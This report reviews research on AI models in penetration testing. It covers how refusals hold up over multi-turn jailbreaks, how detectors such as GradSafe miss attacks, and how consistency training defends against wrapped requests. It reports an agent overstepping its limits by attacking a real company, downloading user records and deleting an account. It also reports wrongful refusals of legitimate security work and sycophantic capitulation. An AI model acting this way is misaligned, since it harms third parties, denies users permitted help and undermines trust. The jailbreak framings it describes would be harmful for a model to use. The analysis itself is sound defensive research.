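Reminders help, but their effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test, adding a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder, but it stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it.

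### A real company with the wrong name

Claude Opus 4.7 is a counterexample to the framework's assumption that an agent will behave better once it knows what its target really is. Its exercise was to break into a fictional company's chat application. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but because of a set-up error, it did. After failing against the intended target, the model searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was within reach. It then downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

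Anthropic replayed parts of this test with different evidence in front of the model and measured how often it continued to act against the company's site:

| Added evidence | Continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct message saying that access was prohibited | 0% |

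The percentages fit 48 replays of each version. The first two rows would then be 33 and 32 replays, which is not a significant difference. Proof that the company was real made no difference because the model already treated the company as real. Evidence about permission had a strong effect. Most of the activity that continued after the notice was only reading.

For most professional work, permission is also the more useful question. Penetration tests normally target a real company's live systems, so finding one is not in itself a reason to refuse. Inspecting the target can reveal that a server with a famous name is only for practice, or that one with a harmless-looking address is live. It can also reveal a notice forbidding access, or show that a system isn't on the list the user supplied. But it can't show whether the owner agreed to the test, and an attacker can put any system on that list.

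### Hospitals and power grids that hire testers

Under the framework, models must refuse every request in the red class, so they don't have to judge whether the tester has permission. But hospitals and power companies also need to find their weaknesses, and this rule would deny their testers help.

The obvious argument for the rule is that an attack on a hospital could kill people. But a test that prevents such an attack is correspondingly valuable. Suppose a successful attack would do harm H. Help from the model raises an attacker's chance of success by a, while the same help gives an honest tester a chance d of preventing an attack of that kind. In the earlier formula, the harm that a refusal prevents is then a × H, and the benefit that it destroys is d × H. Refusing is worthwhile when:

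p × a × H > (1 − p) × d × H

H appears on both sides and cancels out. If 1% of the people asking are attackers, refusing makes sense only when a is more than 99 times as large as d, whether the target is a hospital or a shoe shop. The severity of an attack therefore does not by itself justify a stricter rule for hospitals.

A better argument is that the test itself might do damage. If an agent strays from an appointments website to a machine on a ward, it could hurt a patient even if the user is honest and has a contract. This risk grows with the importance of the target, and no matching benefit offsets it. The ScopeBench results suggest the risk is substantial for the models tested. This risk justifies keeping autonomous agents away from live hospital equipment, but not refusing to review a hospital's code or advise its staff on settings.

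The red class also still depends partly on a target's name, because it is based on who owns a system rather than what the system does. The benchmark's tasks involved things like job applications, parking reservations and a directory of doctors. A flaw in an airport's parking page could expose customers' personal details, but it is unlikely to endanger an aircraft. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the more dangerous targets are internal systems, which their tests could not reach.

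Linder and colleagues separate such cases by how much harm an answer could do. They give their highest risk rating to a request to alter a hospital's backup power system so that it could be slow to switch on in an emergency. A request to tighten the access permissions on an organisation's cloud account gets their lowest rating, and they give no reason to think it would be more dangerous if the organisation were a hospital.

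A ban that relied on names would also mainly block honest users. The models in the benchmark rarely recognised a real site under a different address, and an attacker has good reason to hide the name, while a hospital's own tester does not. Until developers have another way to verify testers, a ban on unsupervised attacks against live critical systems is a reasonable precaution. Extending it to all security work for the organisations that run those systems would leave some of the most important systems with less help than others.

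## How refusals hold up over several turns

Each time a user sends a message, the chat software gives the model the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier answers. The model writes its next reply as a continuation of all that text. A request made late in a conversation is therefore a different input from an identically worded request sent alone.

If a tester begins by mentioning a contract to test a clinic's website, that statement is still part of the model's input twenty messages later, when the work may have moved on to something the contract doesn't cover. Earlier answers also matter, because a model that has learned to continue text plausibly tends to behave as the assistant has so far. After a refusal, the user can ask again, knowing what prompted it. A conversation can also make a model stricter, although researchers often expect these effects to weaken refusals.

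### Earlier answers as precedents

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how earlier answers in a conversation affect models' responses to real security questions. They chose 150 questions from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site, and classed 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. They gave eight models the ambiguous questions with no history, after an invented history in which the assistant had refused the same question twice, and after one in which it had accepted it twice. They repeated this in a smaller test with 20 questions and five models, three times each.

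| History before the question | Full answers, main test | Full answers, repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 93.0% |
| Two refusals | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| Two acceptances | 81.0% | 90.0% |

Earlier refusals in the conversation lowered compliance by 17 to 19 percentage points in both tests. Earlier acceptances raised it by 6 points in the main test but not in the repeat, so that effect is doubtful. Even after two refusals, 397 of 400 benign questions got full answers. This fits the earlier idea of a refusal threshold, since few benign questions should be close to it.

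The models were also more likely to answer in full after the assistant had accepted an unrelated request. In a control with 20 questions, they gave full answers 42% of the time after refusals, 68% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated request about resetting passwords, and 77% after it had accepted the same request.

For an honest tester, one wrongful refusal can therefore lead to more in the same conversation. The effect may be larger or smaller in real use, because the conversation histories were invented and few people send an identical question three times.

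### Failures in the first round

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, scored conversations round by round to see whether refusals weakened gradually. A version of Llama-3.1-70B retrained to write jailbreak attempts pursued five harmful goals against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each of the 15 conversations, one per goal and model, lasted up to ten rounds. Three AI judges scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (a complete answer), and a median score of 4 or more counted as a jailbreak.

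Four of the 15 conversations (27%) ended in a jailbreak. Three of these jailbreaks came in the first round, so single-prompt tests would have found them too. The fourth came in the second round, after the attacker reframed a refused request as a security-awareness exercise. No jailbreaks occurred after that. In the other 11 conversations, refusals became firmer over time, with scores that varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten.

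With so few conversations, the true rate for this kind of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The attacker was also poor at long conversations, because its training examples were all single prompts. In longer trial runs it drifted from its goal and began thanking the other model for its "thoughtful insights". It also refused to write an attack three times, each time when the target was Gemini. Persistence helped this attacker little, but a more skilful one might do better.

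### What Cisco's percentages count

Cisco, the network equipment company, found much larger differences between single prompts and conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
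|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 is 44 of its 2,006 prompts. The 11.16% is a share of attacks, not of conversations, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If Cisco divided the attacks evenly among the models, Claude faced about 466 of them in 97 conversations, and 52 succeeded. Those 52 could all have been in different conversations or concentrated in about 11, so between 11% and 54% of conversations could have included a successful attack.

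The two columns also come from different sets of attacks, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the two other Nova models did far better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. If extra turns simply weakened refusals, they should have done worse.

A longer conversation also gives the attacker more tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. Cisco largely avoids this problem by counting each attack separately, although a later attack can still build on what an earlier one revealed.

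The comparison between the two Grok settings is better controlled because the model and the tests were the same. The multi-turn rate halved when Cisco switched on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem in writing before it answers. All these figures are for models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product might add.

### Giving way on facts

Reasoning also seems to help models stick to correct answers under pressure. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times, for instance by disagreeing, suggesting a wrong answer or claiming to be an expert. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. The exception was Claude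 4.5, which kept its correct answer through all eight challenges on only 317 of 664 questions (48%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS did so on 591 of 621 (95%).

This applies to refusals only by analogy, because none of the questions called for a refusal. A model that abandons a correct fact under pressure has made a mistake, since the fact hasn't changed. A refusal, however, depends partly on the user's purpose, which the user may have good reason to explain after being refused.

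A model's steadiness on facts also seems to be a poor guide to its steadiness in refusing. Claude 4.5 changed its answers more often than any other model in the factual test, yet Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded only 11% to 14% of the time against the three Claude 4.5 models. The versions tested may not match exactly.

### Why detectors miss conversations

A detector built for single prompts looks for signs of harm in one piece of text, but in a conversation those signs may be spread over several messages or appear only in the model's answers. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one such detector, GradSafe, works in such conversations.

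GradSafe pairs the user's text with an agreeable opening to the answer and calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe compares each new gradient with a stored pattern from known harmful requests and gives close matches a high score.

The researchers applied the detector to 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. They scored three user messages at a time and kept the highest score in each conversation. The detector distinguished the jailbreaks from 183 harmless AI-generated conversations, on subjects such as cooking and travel, with an AUC of 0.98, close to perfect. Its AUC was 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs.

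The alarm threshold transferred even worse to real conversations. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 9% of them, but it flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake, but a detector that flags so many conversations is useless.

Giving GradSafe more of the conversation made it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.81 when it scored one message at a time and 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. The researchers attribute the drop to harmless messages, which also contribute to the gradient and so dilute the harmful part. Even when scoring one message at a time, the detector caught only 51% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless conversations.

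GradSafe did even worse on 149 successful attacks by an automated method that escalates gradually. Given one message at a time, it had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Given three messages, it had an AUC of 0.31, which means it usually scored the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chat. The attacker's messages were formal and neutral, and the harmful material was mostly in the model's answers, which GradSafe did not analyze.

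All these results are for Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5-7B the detector was barely better than guessing at any length, and scoring the whole history worked best, so dilution can't be the full explanation.

Added context weakens refusals less when the last message still states the harmful request in full. *ALTSTEER* (2026) used a signal inside the model that indicates when it should refuse. The signal was active for 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and for 89.5% after one harmless exchange on a related topic.

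Detectors that follow the whole conversation are meant to catch harm that builds up gradually. *THRD* (2026) reports that more than 70% of multi-turn attacks get past detection at the first turn. Missing an attack at that point is not necessarily an error, because the first message may be harmless and blocking it would also block honest users who start the same way.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) proposes keeping a running score and stopping the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer collects n attack conversations and marks where each one becomes harmful. To block a share γ of attacks, the method chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of the examples in time. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 90 of them in time. The chance of stopping a new attack in time is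 then at least 90%.

This guarantee holds only if new attacks come from the same mix as the examples. GradSafe's failure on the automated attacks shows how differently a new kind of attack can score. The guarantee also puts no limit on false alarms, so a system that blocked every conversation from the start would satisfy it.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest way for a developer to make the model itself more resistant is to add a safety instruction at the start of the conversation, but the instruction's effect can fade. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between such an instruction and a jailbreak attempt. The instruction helped less as the gap grew, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it.

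Their own defence works throughout the conversation. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, none of which included a jailbreak or a harmful request. They used these to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts an otherwise unchanged model. They then trained a second adapter on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted it from the first. The subtraction should remove the effects of the style and format that the two sets of documents share, leaving mainly the effect of the values.

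On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the first adapter reduced the success of multi-turn attacks by about 15 percentage points, and also subtracting the second brought the reduction to about 30. But the attacks had almost always worked on the undefended model, and many still did. Averaged over three training runs, one version of the defence cut one attack's success rate from 99% to about 75% and another's from 95% to about 59%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, and the model became somewhat worse at coding and using tools. A provider can adjust the adapter's strength, so it could raise the strength just for conversations that look suspicious.

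In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain from training directly on conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about where a conversation is heading, using 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. Training cut the average success rate across seven sets of multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the model still answered 93.3% of the harmless requests in tests for wrongful refusals.

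*TRACE* (2026), which describes an unrelated method with the same name, shows that such protection can make a model refuse many more safe prompts. As the researchers strengthened the method on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 31% to 24%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 12% to 48%. The original model had refused only 5% of safe prompts. The two methods' figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. Miah and colleagues may have done better partly because their training data included sensitive but harmless conversations.

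*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs a plain harmful request with one rewritten prompt, not a whole conversation, so its form of consistency training is less obviously suited to making refusals hold up over several turns.

### Security work in stages

Apart from the experiment with invented histories, most of this evidence comes from general collections of harmful requests. ADVERSA included a phishing email and a program for flooding a network, but not a conversation with an authorised tester. The agents Erdem studied worked on a penetration test over many turns but never refused, so those runs can't show whether a refusal would have lasted.

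Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) come closer to one problem that testers face in *BLINDSPOT*, where permission can change or expire during a simulated task. They tested 13 models as agents in areas such as finance and software operations, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2% and a wrongful refusal rate of 7%, compared with 58% and 33% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's model was therefore worse at telling when an action was allowed, rather than simply more lenient.

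Yang and colleagues also tested longer security conversations. They put 75 of their questions into prepared dialogues that worked through each task in stages and ended by asking for more. Compliance fell from 74.2% for the original questions alone to 57.2%, but it should have risen if longer conversations erode refusals. Even for benign questions, full answers fell from 199 out of 200 to 180. Of the 105 replies that changed from a full answer to a refusal, 57 mentioned the earlier conversation. However, the last request in each dialogue differed from the original question, so the earlier conversation may not explain the whole drop.

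Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, complied more often in the staged dialogues. OpenAI's filters had blocked 29 of the original questions to these models but nothing in the dialogues. That difference is large enough to explain the whole increase, so the filters may have become more permissive without any change in the models.

Honest security work often proceeds in stages too. A tester may first ask how a flaw works, then how to show it is real, and later how to check the fix. A defence that treats gradual escalation as a warning sign could stop many legitimate tests. There are no published results for the detectors and training methods described here on real conversations with penetration testers, so their false alarm rates for this work are unknown. GradSafe's jump from 9% to 91% is a good reason to measure those rates before using such a defence on security work.

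## Training a model to give the same answer to altered prompts

A developer can train a model to give the same answer when a prompt's wording is altered, which researchers call consistency training. Many jailbreaks alter requests that the model already refuses when they are worded plainly. The developer can train the model to answer the altered request as it answers the plain one, without writing new refusals.

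Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of this training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to answer an altered prompt with the same words it gives in answer to the original. Earlier researchers developed it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Activation consistency training (ACT), which the paper introduced, trains the model to have matching internal activations on the two prompts.

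### From a plain request to a training pair

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick a hospital's staff into revealing their passwords, and the model refuses. Another user asks for the same email as part of a novel, and the model writes it. Irpan and colleagues call the plain request p_clean and the altered one p_wrapped, since the added text often surrounds the request like a wrapper. Training on such pairs takes four steps:

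1. The developer collects harmful requests and makes altered versions of each.
2. The model answers both the plain and the altered versions.
3. The developer keeps the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but fulfilled the altered one.
4. The developer trains the model to treat the altered request as it treated the plain one.

Irpan and colleagues took plain requests from HarmBench and paired them with altered versions, which added role-play, put text before or after the request, or hid it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model, depending on how readily the model refused. They discarded the rest because a model that fulfils a plain harmful request would otherwise learn to fulfil the altered version too.

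The model supplies its own target answers, so a developer who changes the refusal rules can generate new targets instead of rewriting old examples.

### Matching the words

In BCT, the model first writes an answer to p_clean, called y_target. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer to p_wrapped. Irpan and colleagues describe the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as the standard cross-entropy. Written out, it is:

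loss = −Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | p_wrapped, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and yᵢ for the i-th token of y_target. P_θ is the probability that the model writes that token after reading the altered request and the earlier tokens of the target. Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for all the target's tokens. The loss is low when the model is likely to refuse the altered request in the words of y_target.

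For the hospital email, suppose y_target has three tokens: "I", "can't" and "help". After the request about the novel, the model gives "I" a probability of 5%. If it writes "I", it gives "can't" 90%, and then "help" 95%. The loss is 3.00 + 0.11 + 0.05, or about 3.15. If training raises the probability of "I" to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.26. Almost all the original loss comes from the first token, because the model is already likely to finish a refusal once it has begun one.

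### Matching the activations

ACT does not use an answer at all. It compares the model's activations as it reads the two requests:

loss = E_{t,l} [ ‖ h_{θ,t,l}(p_wrapped) − sg(h_{θ_init,t,l}(p_clean)) ‖² ]

Here, h_{θ,t,l}(p) is the list of activations at token t and layer l when a model with parameters θ processes prompt p, and θ_init denotes the parameters before training. The double bars with the exponent 2 give the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and E_{t,l} averages these sums over the layers and the tokens compared. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the activations for the plain request fixed as a target, so training can only move the activations for the altered request towards them.

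The two prompts usually differ in length, so ACT compares only the identical text at the end of both. If the hospital request mentions the novel first and then repeats the plain request word for word, ACT can compare all of the repeated text. If the mention of the novel comes last, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. When Irpan and colleagues tried comparing all the tokens, training became unstable.

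As a much simplified example, take one shared token, two layers and two activations per layer:

| Layer | Plain request | Altered request | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The loss is the average of 5 and 1, which is 3. Training brings the loss closer to 0 by making the activations for the request about the novel resemble those for the plain request. If the activations match just before the answer begins, the model should refuse as it did before, although ACT never trained it on a refusal.

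Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and copied in the activations from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

### Fewer jailbreaks, more wrongful refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained four of Google's open Gemma models and its commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off. They measured how often attacks succeeded with altered requests from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and how often the models refused harmless requests from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks.

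| Model | Attack success before | After ACT | After BCT | Harmless requests answered before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

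BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model, but it also made every model refuse more harmless requests. On Gemini, wrongful refusals rose from about 2% to 27%. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they rose from about 10% to 22%. Irpan and colleagues had not tried to limit these refusals, but expected that adding harmless examples to the training data would help. Some of their other BCT settings protected Gemini less but caused fewer wrongful refusals.

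These harmless sets contain only 105 and 86 requests, all chosen because they look harmful. Ordinary users would probably get fewer wrongful refusals than in these tests, but penetration testers might not, since their requests often look harmful too.

BCT seems to have had a smaller effect on other abilities. After BCT, Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7% and Gemini 85.4%. Their MMLU scores before BCT, reported in the sycophancy experiments, were 65.9%, 81.4% and 90.3%. If the two sets of scores are comparable, Gemini lost about five points and the Gemma models lost nothing.

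A simpler alternative is to train a model on refusals written by an older model. For Gemini, this left attack success at 11.2%, and the model still answered 87.5% of the WildJailbreak requests. BCT, which uses fresh answers from the model itself, had a lower attack success rate of 2.9% but did not do better on the share of requests answered.

### Learning from its own attempts

BCT trains on a refusal that the model wrote before training began, so the model never practises on the answers it would actually give to the altered request. A newer method from May 2026, on-policy consistency training, uses those answers instead. The model reads the altered request and writes an answer, which may be harmful. The same model, now acting as a teacher, reads the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For each token yᵢ, the training compares two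 probabilities:

dᵢ = log P_student(yᵢ | altered request, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log P_teacher(yᵢ | plain request, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A large positive dᵢ means the altered wording made the token much more likely, and training discourages that token. Averaging dᵢ over the answers the student writes gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

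In the hospital example, suppose the student starts with "Sure", which has a probability of 80% after the altered request but only 0.1% after the plain one. Then dᵢ is log(0.8 / 0.001), or about 6.7, and training makes that opening less likely. If the student instead starts with "I", which has a probability of 15% after the altered request and 95% after the plain one, dᵢ is about −1.8, and training makes that opening more likely.

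The teacher may give weaker guidance later in the answer because it scores each token as a continuation of the student's opening. The earlier experiments on Llama 2 showed that a model that refuses a plain request may still continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

Training used 100 HarmBench requests, and testing used a separate 100. Before training, a fixed set of rewritten requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time against the three models tested. After training, the success rate was 1% or less with the on-policy method and 4% or less with BCT.

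They then trained another AI model to attack each defended model. The attacking model could revise its prompts after each reply and had up to 40 tries per request. The table gives the results for 83 of the test requests, along with scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success, untrained | After BCT | After on-policy training | Maths score, untrained | After BCT | After on-policy training |
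|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

The study's main text gives lower figures for BCT on the two Qwen models, 12% and 4%, but the on-policy method does better than BCT on both models with either set of figures. A true rate of about 4% could also produce a result of 0 out of 83.

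BCT's zero on gpt-oss-20b doesn't count as a success, because the training severely damaged the model. It scored 3.5% on hard four-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, so it must have failed to give a usable answer to most of them. The developers also reported that it wrongly refused many more requests than the on-policy version did. The BCT run used nine passes through its training examples, whereas Irpan and colleagues used one, so the training settings may have caused much of the damage.

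On-policy training also made the models worse at some tasks. Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points in mathematics and 19 on the science questions, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on a test of following precise instructions. The method did less damage than BCT in most of these comparisons, but the losses were still substantial.

The clearest figures on wrongful refusals after on-policy training come from a separate experiment that taught models to mention safety risks in everyday advice. The developers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it answered harmless questions on related subjects. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, and the other two models' scores did not fall. The method therefore does not always cause many wrongful refusals, but training on harmful requests might have a different effect.

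### Reasoning models reverse the ranking

ACT did much better in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026), which trained five reasoning models, each on about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, ACT kept the attack success rate at or below 4% on four of the five models. When an AI attacker adapted to each model, ACT kept the attacker's success rate near zero on three. BCT was generally less reliable, though the two methods performed about equally on gpt-oss-20b.

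A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. BCT has to train it to reproduce all of them, while ACT only has to set the right activations at the start. Shah and colleagues also assumed that an altered request might share no words with the plain one, so they compared about six tokens that are the same whatever the user writes, at the end of the user's message and the beginning of the model's turn.

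To protect the models' usefulness, Shah and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training:

L_total = L_harmful + λ × L_benign

L_harmful is the ACT or BCT loss on the harmful pairs. L_benign is the same loss on harmless prompts, each paired with itself, so it discourages the model from changing its behaviour on them. λ sets the weight of L_benign. After this training, all five models scored within a few points of their original MMLU results. They include gpt-oss-20b after BCT, which is further evidence that BCT did not have to ruin the model in the on-policy study.

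So neither form is clearly better in general. The two studies used different models, amounts of data and attacks, and only Shah and colleagues let an attacker adapt to the defence. MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model wrongly refuses security work.

### Conversations and security requests

Researchers have trained models on pairs of prompts that differ in earlier turns, but to reduce distressed-sounding replies rather than to protect refusals. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which often writes as if distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Each pair had a plain version, containing only a question, and an altered version, containing the same question and up to 20 turns of rejection.

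By the 20th turn, the untrained model gave highly distressed replies in 62% of conversations about everyday tasks and 89% of those about maths puzzles. BCT reduced both figures to zero. ACT and two similar methods raised the rate on everyday tasks to between 85% and 90%. Gautam and colleagues explain that these methods need matching text to compare, which a single question and a 20-turn conversation don't provide.

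It is unclear whether this training makes a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues report a change from 0.49 to 0.87 on ClearHarm, but they describe it as a rise in attack success in one place and a rise in refusals in another.

None of these studies, from Irpan and colleagues' to Gautam and colleagues', trained a model to keep refusing a harmful request after a long conversation. None reports training on penetration testers' requests or on pairs of prompts that differ in whether the user claims to have permission. HarmBench includes some requests about breaking into computers, so a few of these may have been in the training data. But they are openly harmful, so results on them would not show how the training affects a model's answers to a tester with a contract.

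### Good hints lose their influence too

Consistency training works as intended only if the added words should not affect the answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the researchers gave two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a user's suggested answer. Some hints were right and others wrong, so the added words were sometimes worth following. An ideal method would teach a model to resist the wrong hints and still benefit from the right ones.

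In tests, none of BCT, ACT and two related methods taught models to reject wrong hints while still following right ones. On questions that the models got wrong without help, they followed both kinds of hint more than half the time before training and far less after it. Compared with the drop for wrong hints, the drop for right hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger.

The training did little to reward models for telling correct hints from wrong ones. About 80% of the training hints were wrong. Even when a hint was correct, the target was the answer the model had given without the hint, which was often wrong. For Gemma, this target disagreed with 144 of the 239 correct hints, so in those cases BCT trained the model to reject a correct hint.

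One version of BCT used the correct answers to choose the training targets. It kept correct targets, corrected wrong ones when the hint was right, and dropped the remaining examples. The models stayed more willing to follow good hints, but they resisted bad hints less.

How well the training worked also depended on where the hint appeared. In the main training, all the hints came before the question, and the models resisted hints much less when they came after the answer choices. When hints came at the end of the prompt, ACT reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong ones by less than a tenth. Training with hints in several positions helped with hints at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the beginning. A developer who tests only the trained position could therefore greatly overestimate the protection.

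The models were small and were picking multiple-choice answers rather than deciding whether to refuse, so the figures don't apply to penetration testing. The same problem probably arises there, because training a model to ignore false claims of permission gives it no way to recognise true ones. Permission is also harder to judge than a multiple-choice hint, because a capable model can work out whether a suggested answer is right but can't check a claim about a contract.

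Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach for hints. Other researchers trained models with hints that were right half the time and gave rewards only for correct answers, and the models kept the benefit of the right hints. To do the same for claims of permission, developers would need to know which users were telling the truth during training, and the model would still need some evidence to tell those users from the rest.

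### Changes that should count

One way to decide which changes in wording should affect an answer is to use the earlier formula for when a refusal is worthwhile. Under that formula, a change should matter only if it affects how likely the user is to be an attacker, how much harm a refusal prevents, or how much benefit it destroys.

| Change to the request | What it changes | Effect it should have |
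|---|---|---|
| A stray space, a string of gibberish or a demand for a list | Nothing relevant | None |
| A fictional story around the same working instructions | Usually nothing, since the instructions also work outside the story | None |
| A new name for exactly the same work | Nothing relevant | None |
| A repair instead of an exploit | The harm and the benefit | Often makes an answer more appropriate |
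| A practice server instead of a hospital's | The harm | Makes an answer more appropriate, if the model can check the target |
| A stated plan to steal data | The likelihood that the user is an attacker | Makes a refusal more appropriate |
| A claim of permission | The likelihood that the user is an attacker, by an unknown amount | Depends on who makes such claims |

The first three rows suit consistency training. A developer loses little by teaching a model to ignore gibberish, and a phishing email is just as useful to a criminal if the prompt attributes it to a character in a novel. Training on renamed tasks still requires care, because "review" and "fix" can describe nearly the same work on one program and different work on another.

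A claim of permission is harder to classify. If the task is one the developer would refuse to everyone, such as tampering with a hospital's emergency power, the model should ignore the claim. It should also ignore the claim under the content-based policy of Linder and colleagues, which gives no weight to a user's stated purpose. But some developers want the model to help testers with work it would refuse to anonymous users. For these developers, a true claim should change the answer, so they shouldn't train the model to ignore all such claims.

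Such training might also affect how a model responds to permission that the system has confirmed. None of these studies tested whether a model trained to ignore a user's claim would still respond to a reliable record of the same fact. The results on hints suggest that a developer shouldn't assume it would.

Ignoring context can also make a model too permissive. If someone asks how to reset an account's password and adds that the account belongs to a former partner who mustn't find out, the addition is the best reason to refuse. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. They found only small effects on ordinary instruction-following, but did not test the models exhaustively.

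In other cases, training a model to ignore a claim could prevent wrongful refusals. For example, Llama's refusals of English court documents rose sharply when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Training it to give the same answer with and without the claim might remove most of those extra refusals. The jailbreak studies didn't test this, because their pairs trained the model to refuse more often.

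### When the plain refusal was wrong

Consistency training can also spread a mistake, because it treats the model's answer to the plain request as correct. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by giving open models bad habits and then applying consistency training. In models already trained to be sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

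Irpan and colleagues had found that the same methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered the plain questions well, so training spread good behaviour, while the sycophantic models often answered even the plain questions badly.

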